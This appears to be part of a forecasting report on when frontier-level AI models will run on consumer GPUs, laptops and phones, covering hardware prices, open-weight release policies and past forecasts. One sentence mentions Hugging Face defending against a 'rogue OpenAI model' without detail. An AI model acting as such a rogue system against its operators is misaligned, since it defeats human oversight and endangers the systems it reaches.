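For an app developer, slower replacement may matter more than the price. On IDC's figures, people will buy about 490 million fewer phones over 2026 and 2027 than if sales had stayed at their 2025 level, a drop of nearly a fifth. But most of the lost sales are of cheap phones that would have run a useful model poorly or not at all. Shipments of phones at $200 or more are forecast to rise from about 734 million in 2025 to 773 million in 2027, although some of these are phones that would have sold for less than $200 in 2025.

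PCs face similar pressure. IDC expects their average price to be 34.8% higher in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and to rise another 15.7% over 2027.

### What a graphics card costs now

The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999. *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) reported market prices above $8,000 by October 2026 and rumours that Nvidia was ending production. Nvidia denies discontinuing the card, but TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* says that shops have none near the launch price.

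Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren* found German prices starting at €6,735 for the RTX 5090 and €1,579 for the 16 GB RTX 5080. In late November, a Czech shop was selling the RTX 5080 for 68 to 86% above Nvidia's recommended price.

Buyers can get more memory on a professional card. The 48 GB RTX Pro 5000 costs $8,599 or more (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). The 96 GB RTX Pro 6000 has risen in price from $8,565 at launch to $16,000 (Engadget, *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*).

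| Card | Memory | Price in autumn 2026 | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | From €1,579 | €99 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Over $8,000 | $250 |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 48 GB | From $8,599 | $179 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | $16,000 | $167 |

Scarce memory explains only part of these prices. Nvidia can also use the RTX 5090's graphics chip, in the same configuration, in the 84 GB RTX Pro 5500. TechRadar cites a Reuters report that three Chinese companies ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders passed six million, at least twice what Nvidia could make in 2027, so Nvidia has little reason to use the chips in gaming cards.

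A fixed budget buys less memory than it did in 2025. Epoch AI's study of gaming cards put the 32 GB RTX 5090 at under $2,500, but that money now buys a new Nvidia gaming card with 16 GB. By Epoch AI's memory calculation, this reduces the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to 12 or 13 billion, so models have to halve in size another 1.7 times. That adds six months to the wait at the densing law's rate, or 20 months if each halving takes a year. The date of the first usable run doesn't change, because some people already own 32 GB cards, but wide ownership of capable cards will take longer.

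### Whether the next card will have more memory

A 48 GB successor to the RTX 5090 would be easy to design, because the current card uses sixteen 2 GB memory chips and 3 GB chips already exist. TweakTown's *4GB and 6GB GDDR7 chips could enable 192GB workstation GPUs by 2027-28* (2026) reports a leaker's claim that denser chips could arrive by 2027 or 2028. Sixteen 4 GB chips would give 64 GB.

Nvidia has not announced its RTX 60 generation, and the unconfirmed specifications in Hardwareluxx's report list only 32 GB of memory for the RTX 6090, so forecasters can't count on a 48 GB card. Most recent rumours put the generation's faster cards in 2028, and TecStudio's *GeForce RTX 60 da Nvidia pode atrasar mais* (2026) reports that a shortage of graphics memory could delay them further. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 6060 GPU could disappoint for gaming performance* quotes a leaker who expects the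 budget model in 2029.

Memory prices have reportedly already stopped a smaller upgrade. Centrum.cz relays a report that Nvidia shelved an unannounced 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 because 3 GB memory chips cost about three times as much as 2 GB ones. Hardwareluxx reports that 3 GB chips cost $60 to $70 each, so the memory for a 48 GB card would cost about $1,000.

Even if the 48 GB card appears, the largest model it could run would have only about 70 billion parameters. The model size needed would then have to halve 0.8 fewer times, so the capability would arrive less than three months sooner at the densing law's rate, or nearly ten months sooner if the size needed halves once a year.

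### Running a model that doesn't fit in memory

The program Colibrì leaves most of a model on disk and reads the parts it needs for each token. Ferreira calls it slow, and a rough calculation for Inkling, another large model, shows why. The 4-bit version of Inkling uses about 24 GB of its weights per token. Reading all of that from disk at 6 GB per second would take four seconds per token, or 22 hours for a 20,000-token answer.

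Keeping the most-used experts in memory makes the model much faster. If only a quarter of the data came from disk, the same answer would take five to six hours. The speedup depends on how often the model reuses the same experts, so a change of subject could slow the model down.

The developer Edge0 (2026) claims much better results for Edge0-145B, an open model designed for this kind of loading. It reports peak memory use of 29 GB and more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop. The speed is plausible on the best machines. The model uses about 10 billion parameters per token, or 5.4 GB at 4 bits, so an M5 Max could produce at most 114 tokens per second.

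The memory claim is harder to accept. According to Edge0's own description, the model keeps about 40 GB of experts in system memory, with the most-used ones in graphics memory, and another 48 GB of vocabulary data on disk. If the 29 GB covers only graphics memory, the model needs about 69 GB of memory in total, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Until someone else measures its memory use, a forecaster should treat Edge0-145B as a model for expensive laptops.

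Edge0 also says that its 35-billion-parameter model runs on an iPhone 18 Pro Max at more than 37 tokens per second in about 2.5 GB of memory. At that speed, flash storage that reads 4 GB per second could supply only about 0.1 GB per token, so nearly all the data used for each token would already have to be in memory. The claim could be true if the model reuses the same experts most of the time. If independent tests confirm both the speed and the quality, limits on phone model size that are based on total parameters would be far too low.

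Moving weights to storage doesn't completely avoid the shortage, because flash memory prices have risen even faster than DRAM prices. But most device owners already have some free disk space.

### Linking several desktops

Another option is to combine the memory of several computers. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 800 billion parameters that needs 1 TB of memory. According to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), the model can run on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB each, or on four with 256 GB each, which cost about $38,000.

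That is about $37 per GB, less than a quarter of the RTX Pro 6000's price per GB. The setup is still far too expensive for a household, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. If each machine holds different layers, every token has to pass through all the machines in turn, so adding machines makes room for a larger model but doesn't make a single answer faster.

A terabyte for 800 billion parameters is about 10 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the weights would take about 430 GB and might fit on one 512 GB machine, though with some loss of quality. Compression could halve the number of computers needed, even without a smaller model.

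### Why long tasks strain cheap devices

Intelligence per Watt mainly measures single replies, but much of the work people want from frontier models takes many steps. The times below are for a device that writes 152,000 tokens, as Inkling 2 Mini does for an average task on the Artificial Analysis index. The last column assumes that speed falls by 30 to 50% after the first 10,000 tokens, as it does on recent MacBooks:

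| Starting speed | Time at constant speed | Time with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens per second | 8.4 hours | 12 to 16 hours |
| 20 tokens per second | 2.1 hours | 3 to 4 hours |
| 50 tokens per second | 51 minutes | 71 to 98 minutes |

Software that regularly shortens the text in memory would avoid some of the slowdown, but the model might lose details it needs later. Keeping all the text takes a lot of memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* finds that the larger mixture-of-experts models become marginal past 64,000 tokens even with 128 GB.

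Long tasks also use a lot of energy. Edge0 gives a typical power of about 120 W for its laptop setup. At 80 tokens per second, a 152,000-token task would take 32 minutes and use 63 watt-hours, well over half the capacity of even a large laptop battery. On a phone at 37 tokens per second, the same task would take 68 minutes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the iPhone 16 Pro chip's peak power at about 12 W, so the task would use up to 14 watt-hours, roughly a full charge for many phones.

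Data centres have an advantage that better consumer chips won't remove, because a server can read a model's weights once and use them for many customers' tokens, while a personal device usually serves one person. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 requests together gave 11 to 20 times as much successful work per unit of energy as handling them one at a time.

Faster memory in cheap devices therefore helps even if capacity stays the same. For a model whose speed depends on bandwidth, the rise from 400 to 614 GB per second cuts a three-hour task to about two hours. A model that needs half as many tokens for the same work would save even more time and would also help people who can't afford a new device.

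## Whether developers will keep releasing the weights

A capability reaches a private device only if someone trains a model small enough to run there and publishes its weights. Forecasters have measured lags and halving times only over a period when several companies were releasing the weights of good models for free. Companies could stop for commercial or political reasons, and forecasters could not predict this from trends in model size or memory.

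### Who makes the small models

After the start of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team made most of the models that were first to reach a frontier score on a gaming card, including QwQ-32B and Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507. DeepSeek's distilled models of January 2025 also started from Qwen weights. The main exceptions were Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

A lot depends on the Qwen team. In July 2026, a contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* remarked in passing that everyone good at Qwen had quit. Qwen3.8 27B was available a month later, so the departures hadn't ended the series, but that model may have been nearly finished when people left.

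Inkling 2 Mini matched Qwen3.8 27B's index score about three months later, which gives a rough estimate of the delay if Alibaba stopped releasing weights. If Alibaba had kept its model private, and no other small model had reached that score in the meantime, a model with that score would have reached gaming cards in November instead of August.

The open models for phones mentioned so far come mainly from Google, Tencent and Nvidia. Apple and Google also build small models into their phones' software without publishing the weights. For an app developer, such a model counts as capability reaching phones if the phone maker lets apps use it. An attacker gains much less from it, because the phone maker decides what the model may do and can change it in an update.

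### Why companies give models away

A company can profit from a free model if it sells something people use with the model. Nvidia sells chips, and Alibaba and Google rent out servers. The same ChinaTalk contributor points out that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such second product. He thinks their chief executives sincerely believe in open source, but the companies still have to pay for research and training.

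Developers can earn some money from models whose weights they publish. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, notes that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to its models after publishing the weights. On 27 July 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement.

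A developer that releases a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can still earn hosting fees, because nearly everyone has to pay someone to run it. The owner of a gaming card can run a 27-billion-parameter model without paying anyone. Releasing such a model probably loses the developer few sales, since it could charge very little for access anyway, but it also brings in no hosting fees. Small models therefore depend more on indirect benefits, such as winning over programmers who later pay for a larger model, and a company short of money could easily cut its small models.

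### Support for open weights in the United States

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter in July 2026 supporting open weights (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The August version of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon as signatories, and hardware makers such as AMD, Intel, Dell and Lenovo.

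The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model. In a recent case that supports the first argument, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

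But the letter asks lawmakers to avoid early restrictions and doesn't commit any company to publishing a model. OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their flagship models closed. Actual releases are better evidence, and American companies released several models in the second half of 2026, including Amazon Ergo, Meta's Muse Spark Open and the Inkling 2 models. Of these, only Inkling 2 Mini is known to fit on a gaming graphics card.

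So far, the White House has not restricted open models either. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. On 4 August, officials told American companies in a closed meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too, and that the tests apply only to closed American models with leading cyber abilities.

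This exemption is a weak basis for a forecast. The White House gave it in private and may never publish the framework. Xinhua's sources said that open models could face review later if their abilities increased sharply. In July, the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models, although his company opposes a blanket ban on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

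### Limits on the most capable Chinese models

Chinese developers became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of Hy4 before releasing it. Both decisions came after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban in October on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. That month, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

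On 3 December, DeepSeek published rules for its own releases. It will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. The Russian business site Inc. Russia describes three levels:

| Level | Model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
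| L2 | At or above the best open models, below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with release in stages |
| L3 | At or above the best closed models in at least one area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show that margin, it may delay the release, release a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. It will also test models with the protections of its online service switched off, since a downloaded copy won't have them, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek hasn't announced that it will withhold any particular model.

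The levels are relative, so a model that counts as L3 today drops to L2 once closed models improve enough. The rules may therefore delay the release of a given ability more often than they prevent it. However, a model drops to L1 only when a better open model exists, which could take a long time if every developer adopted the same rules and held back its strongest models.

Most laptop-size models would be L1 from the start, because they are well behind the best large open models. A small model trained specifically for hacking could be an exception, since DeepSeek compares models area by area. The bigger danger for most small models is that other developers lose a large open model to distil from. A company that keeps its flagship private can still use it to train its own small models, so Alibaba could still release small Qwen models even though its flagship is closed.

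### Delays and weakened versions

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It released them as promised, 12 days after the launch. Using the launch date instead of the weights' release date would reduce Raschka's figure of 64 days behind the frontier to 52.

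A twelve-day delay between launching a model and releasing its weights hardly matters when the total lag to a gaming card is about a year. But if staged releases stretched the delay to six months, forecasters would have to add most of that to the open-weight lag. They should also record the launch and release dates separately, because otherwise a growing delay would look like slower technical progress.

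A developer can also publish a weaker model than it could have made. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. By Moonshot's own figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solves 81% of the problems on a hard cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The share of unsolved problems doubled, but 81% is still a high score. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data is cost-effective but can't eliminate the risk.

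If more developers do this, cyber ability will reach cheap devices later than general ability does. A forecast for defenders would then need cyber scores for the released version, because a general index would give a date that is too early.

### If developers lost access to frontier outputs

Open models may also depend on closed ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fake accounts to train their own models on answers collected from Claude, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, argued that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier through talent, distillation and ways around American controls on chip exports. It estimated that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping the distillation and closing the gaps in the chip controls.

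Anthropic competes with these laboratories and is asking governments to act against them, and only Anthropic can check its account records. It does cite some evidence from China, including a former ByteDance researcher's description of distillation as a shortcut that saves laboratories from producing their own training data.

The July letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want narrow laws against unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models. OpenAI and Google signed it, although Anthropic says both have publicly condemned distillation attacks. The two positions are compatible, because a laboratory can distil its own model, or an open one whose licence allows it, without using fake accounts.

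Anthropic's estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead gives a rough upper limit on how much cutting off access would delay open models. The leading open models are Chinese, and open models are now six to seven months behind the frontier. A lead of 12 to 24 months would add 5 to 18 months to that gap, raising the total lag to a gaming card from about 12 months to between 17 and 30. Blocking distillation alone should add less, since the estimate also assumes tighter chip controls.

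If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, American open models could limit the delay. By Raschka's count, Amazon Ergo was 111 days further behind the frontier at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American models continued to trail Chinese ones by that much, losing every Chinese release would add less than four months to the open-weight lag, and the total would be closer to 16 months than 30.

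Cutting off access to closed models would also leave the second part of the lag mostly unchanged. Small-model developers can learn from large open models that people have already downloaded, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro allows anyone to modify and redistribute it. But if no stronger open model followed, progress from this source would eventually stop.

### Putting the release into the forecast

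A forecaster can separate the technical question from the release question by making the forecast conditional: "If at least two developers keep publishing models for 32 GB cards, one of those models will match this score by December 2027." If releases stop, the forecast is void and does not show an error in the lag or halving time it was based on.

Anyone who has to act on the forecast also needs the overall chance:

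P(arrival) = P(releases continue) × P(arrival if they continue) + P(releases stop) × P(arrival if they stop)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the main developers keep releasing weights. If they do, the forecaster sees a 70% chance that the ability runs on a gaming card by the end of 2027. If they stop, the chance might be 10%, since a leak or a smaller group could still make that happen in time. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%.

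The chance of release may be much lower for models with dangerous abilities. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's writers forecast what would happen to the first Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities. Three of them put the chance of an open release with little government intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%. A fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model secret, and put the chance of that at 45%.

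If the chance of a release is 33% instead of 80% and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 falls to 30%. There may then be no date by which arrival is more likely than not. Even if a release made arrival certain in the long run, the overall chance would level off at 40% unless a leak or a smaller group's success became more likely over time. A forecast that gave only the date conditional on a release would leave this out.

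The 33% figure is for a flagship model, and it is already out of date. Since July, Alibaba has kept a flagship closed and Moonshot has published a weakened one. Moonshot's case also shows that a developer may openly release a model without its most dangerous skills, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of this separately.

Having more developers raises the chance of a release less if a single decision can bind several of them. If three developers each had a one-in-three chance of releasing such a model and decided independently, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If one regulator decided for all three, the chance would be only 33%. China's proposed export rules could bind Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai all at once, so a forecaster should give more weight to one capable American developer than to another Chinese one.

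## How published forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of this kind that give a date were made in mid-2026, so it is too early to judge nearly all of them. The forecast with the most precise date has reached that date, but it was about open models of any size rather than models on a cheap device.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin published a line of best fit that put the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at zero by about 3 December. The same post found that the average lag across 18 measures was flat at just under five months, which gives a second forecast for that date of about 150 days.

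Both forecasts were wrong, in opposite directions. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. On 17 June, yaroslavvb had put the lag at 3.4 months, or about 103 days, so assuming no change would have been off by only ten days, less than either forecast.

The sizes of these errors are approximate because Raschka measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, while Dborin's line used the Intelligence Index. The line was also wrong on the Intelligence Index. When version 5 of that index came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so by 3 December Kimi had been behind for more than a month.

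The verdict doesn't depend on how one defines the lag either. An open model's score usually falls between the scores of two closed models, and scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the lag when it does. Counting back to the closed model just above the open one makes the lag look too short, and counting back to the one just below makes it look too long. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines to both groups and compare the lines. Raschka's figure of 93 days uses the closed model above. Using the one below would give at most 177 days, because Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 on 9 June.

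In older research, Epoch AI estimated that open models of any size were 5 to 22 months behind. This was a measurement, but a reader could have used it as a forecast for 2026. The lag of six to seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index is near the short end of that range, and Raschka's three months is below it.

### A 2022 forecast about training on small devices

In *Federated Self-supervised Speech Representations*, Gao, Fernandez-Marques and colleagues (2022) asked when small devices could train a speech model together. To keep recordings private, each device would learn from its own and send only the updated model to a server. They predicted that by 2027 small devices would compute as fast as Nvidia's A40, a data-centre card of the time. They also expected mid-range boards to have about as much memory as the A40, which has 48 GB.

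Gao and colleagues based their speed forecast on a measurement. With ten devices sharing the work, training would take 2.3 days if each were as fast as an A40. On the Jetson Xavier NX, a small board with 8 GB of memory, it would take 15 days, about 6.5 times as long. They assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months and concluded that it would grow eightfold in five years, though at that rate it would grow tenfold. Closing a 6.5-fold gap would take about four years, so their figures imply a date of 2026.

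The choice of device matters more than that slip. The same calculation gives very different dates for the four devices they tested:

| Device in 2022 | Training time | Matches the A40 at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier AGX | 9 days | 2025 |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 15 days | 2026 |
| MacBook Pro (2019) | 110 days | 2030 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 456 days | 2033 |

The memory forecast has come true only for expensive machines. NVIDIA's *Which laptops can run serious local AI models* (2026) advertises laptops with up to 128 GB of memory, and Apple has sold such laptops since 2023. But Gao and colleagues' forecast was for mid-range boards, and they based it on little more than a bigger board already having 32 GB. Phone memory has hardly increased. The phone chips in the 2022 paper came with 8 to 16 GB, and the iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB.

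The speed forecast is harder to score. NVIDIA claims up to one petaflop for its new laptops, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. The 2022 tests trained models with 16- and 32-bit numbers, so the speeds aren't directly comparable. To score the forecast, someone would have to repeat the timing on a current mid-range board. This is possible because the forecast specifies the model, data and hardware, and assumes that the model won't grow.

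Three of the five authors worked at Samsung AI, and Samsung makes phones. But they had little reason to exaggerate the wait, because they hoped their estimate would push other researchers to beat it.

### A prediction scored by its own author

Osman says he predicted in December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single 96 GB RTX Pro 6000. He says this had happened by March 2026, but doesn't name a test that supports the claim.

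The available measurements don't support his prediction. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the first open model to pass Opus 4.5 was Kimi K2.6, in April 2026. It has a trillion parameters and needs about 540 GB at 4 bits. He may have had particular coding jobs in mind, and a smaller model could have matched Opus on those. But he didn't specify them in the prediction, so nobody else can check it.

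### Forecasts that are still open

Osman has more recently forecast that a model in GLM-5.2's class will run on a 32 GB RTX 5090 by late 2027. He runs Osmantic, a company that helps people deploy AI on their own hardware, and he ended his talk by asking whether the audience should buy a graphics card.

His forecast still looks achievable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on the card, would probably score about 44 on that version, judging by its near-tie with MiniMax M3 on version 5. That leaves roughly seven points to gain in about a year. The best models on a 128 GB laptop gained 18 points a year on version 4.0 between 2024 and 2026. However, the best score for a model of about 27 billion parameters didn't rise between August and November 2026.

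Yuchen Jin's forecast is more ambitious. In an August 2026 post that Hesam (2026) quoted, he predicted that a gaming PC would run "Fable 5-class intelligence locally at decent speed" by the end of 2027. His evidence was that in 2024 a PC with an RTX 4090 ran Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens per second, and in 2026 one with an RTX 5090 ran the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24.

Those examples measure size and speed, not ability. Much of the speedup also comes from the model's design. The dense Llama model reads about 40 GB per token, while DeepSeek V4 Flash reads about 7 GB (13 billion parameters at 4 bits).

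Whether Jin's forecast comes true may depend on what counts as a gaming PC. At 4 bits, DeepSeek V4 Flash takes about 153 GB, so most of it has to sit in the PC's main memory. Amazon Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, reached roughly Fable 5's level on 1 December 2026. Matching that level at V4 Flash's size, 284 billion parameters, would take about two halvings. The densing law allows 3.5 months for each, which gives June 2027, well before Jin's deadline. Fitting the whole model on the 32 GB card would take 4.8 halvings, which gives April 2028, after the deadline. However, adding the 12-month lag measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Fable 5's release date gives June 2027 even for the card.

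Hesam replied that at this rate a Raspberry Pi would run Mythos-level open models by 2027, which was probably a joke.

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* forecasts when a model as good as Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air. He extends separate trends for frontier models, open models and models that fit on a laptop, and assumes that open models are about four months behind the frontier. His date of 2029 is only for matching Fable 5 on benchmarks. He expects equal performance in real use 6 to 12 months later, a delay that most other forecasters don't include. He also published his data and code.

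The halving-time formula gives the same date if the densing law holds. Going from 1.1 trillion parameters to the 8 billion that fit on a 16 GB laptop takes 7.1 halvings, which would be complete at the end of 2028. If each halving takes six months, the date moves to mid-2030. Pateder calls his forecast conservative because it assumes no improvement in laptops. That argument is weaker now that memory prices have risen, because $1,000 may soon buy a laptop with less memory than it does today.

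In July 2026, the blogger solresol made a forecast by adding up lags. He estimated that frontier capability takes 4 to 8 months to reach open-weight models, another 10 to 20 months to reach a consumer graphics card, and 12 more to reach an ordinary office computer. He expects a consumer card to run a model of Claude Mythos's class in 2028 or perhaps 2029, and office computers to run the equivalent of Fable 5 in late 2029.

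His total of 14 to 28 months for frontier capability to reach a graphics card is longer than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months, which may be partly because of how he judges a match. He notes that Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, is certainly better than GPT-4o. But a model that fits on a 32 GB card had already matched GPT-4o on several tests more than a year earlier.

The forecast also depends on its starting date. He counts from the end of 2026, when he assumes other companies' general models will match Mythos. Counting the same lags from Mythos Preview itself, in April 2026, gives June 2027 to August 2028. He sells a game about AI forecasting, but he also calls himself "demonstrably terrible at forecasting" and says his past predictions were too cautious.

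*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* predicts that the best model on a 128 GB laptop will score about 75 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2027. In the scores published in April 2026, the best model in any data centre had 60 on the same version of the index. A laptop model would have to beat that by about 15 points within 13 months. If laptop models kept gaining points at their past average rate, the best one would reach about 65.

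| Forecaster | Made | Capability level | Device | Method | Predicted date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | Training speed and memory of an A40 | Mid-range edge board | Computing power doubles every 18 months | 2027 | Open; memory reached only on expensive laptops |
| Osman | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | One 96 GB card | Not stated | Not stated | He says met by March 2026; tests disagree |
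| *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* | May 2026 | 75 on Intelligence Index v4.0 | 128 GB laptop | Score doubles every 10.7 months | May 2027 | Open; unlikely, and the index has changed |
| Dborin | June 2026 | No open-weight lag | Any | Straight line through past lags | 3 December 2026 | Missed; lag of 93 days |
| Osman | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32 GB RTX 5090 | Densing law | Late 2027 | Open; looks achievable |
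| solresol | July 2026 | Claude Mythos | Consumer graphics card | Sum of lags | 2028, perhaps 2029 | Open |
| solresol | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Office computer | Sum of lags | Late 2029 | Open |
| Jin, quoted by Hesam | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Gaming PC | Two past examples | End of 2027 | Open; depends on whether main memory counts |
| Pateder | 2026 | Claude Fable 5, on benchmarks | Ordinary laptop | Trend lines | 2029 | Open |

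### Recurring faults

Several of these forecasts rely on a single index, and a forecast can look right on one index but not on another. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 at 57 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5 had been the first closed model to reach that score, on 9 June, so Kimi K3 was 48 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. That lag seemed to fit Dborin's line, but on the Progress Index the same release was 95 days behind.

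An index can also change before the forecast comes due. The laptop forecast came with a warning that this was likely, and Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.0 within weeks, which lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5 points. By November, the index had reached version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Tying a forecast to one version doesn't fully prevent the problem, because one test with a 15% weight converts ratings into index points on a set scale, which Artificial Analysis says it may adjust as models improve.

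Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for comparisons over time. The index estimates general ability statistically from many tests. A forecast for 2028 could name that index and its version, with a second index as a fallback. Naming a reference model would also help, because someone could then run both it and the new model on whatever tests exist by then.

Forecasters often leave out how fast the model must run and how much text it must handle. Jin asks for "decent speed", and Osman gives neither a speed nor a context length. The laptop series sets a minimum speed of 5 tokens per second but no minimum context length. Andrew Chen also gives no exact date, asking only whether an equivalent of Fable will run on a high-end consumer card "in a few years".

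Most of the forecasts also give a single date, with no range or probability. The 3 December forecast is precise to the day, but small changes in the data would have moved the date by months. In yaroslavvb's measurements, the lag fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 2.2 months in April 2026, then rose to 3.4 months in June. A line from the December 2024 point through the April point reaches zero in September 2026, while a line from the same starting point through the June point reaches zero in March 2027.

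The record is too short to show which method works best. No forecast for a cheap device has yet come due with a result that outsiders can check. The pending forecasts from 2026 will not be fully independent tests, because forecasters made them within a few months of each other and they all depend on developers continuing to publish weights. If developers stopped, most of these forecasts could fail together, whatever their methods. For now, hindcasts such as those for GPT-4 and o1 are a better guide to the size of the errors, although a forecaster who already knows the answer can choose a flattering case.

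## Putting a range on the date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, will run on a 32 GB graphics card. This case is convenient because an open model of known size reached about the same level two months later. The dates below only illustrate the method. Several inputs are judgements, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

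Raschka counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as level with Fable 5.1 because it scored 337 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a score Fable 5.1 was the first to reach. The date to forecast is therefore when an open model with at most 40 billion parameters, the card's limit at 4 bits, first reaches 337 on that index.

### Two methods, two sets of dates

Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 12 months in 2025. Adding that to September 2026 gives a range of March to September 2027. The only newer match on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had a lag of 12 months, which suggests a date near the end of that range.

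The halving-time method starts from the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is almost certainly 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion per token. Metro Libre gives both figures, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description page for the older model, lists the same two. Moonshot's statement on K3.1 Pro gives its size only as "3T-class" and describes it as an upgrade of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the last stage of training. The Tribune calls it a 3-trillion-parameter model, but using that figure would add only a tenth of a halving.

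Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore 6.1 halvings from fitting on the card, like Kimi K3. Counting from 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights:

| Halving time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 21 months | August 2028 |
| 6 months | 37 months | November 2029 |
| 12 months | 74 months | December 2032 |

Even the fastest of these rates gives a date almost a year after the latest one from the lag.

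### Why the dates disagree

The lag implies that the model will arrive by September 2027. For that to happen, the required size would have to halve every 1.6 months from 2.8 trillion, which is faster than any rate measured between open models of known size, or the starting size would have to be smaller. The halving times imply later dates. For the model to arrive in August 2028, the lag would have to be almost 24 months, twice what the ECI showed in April 2026.

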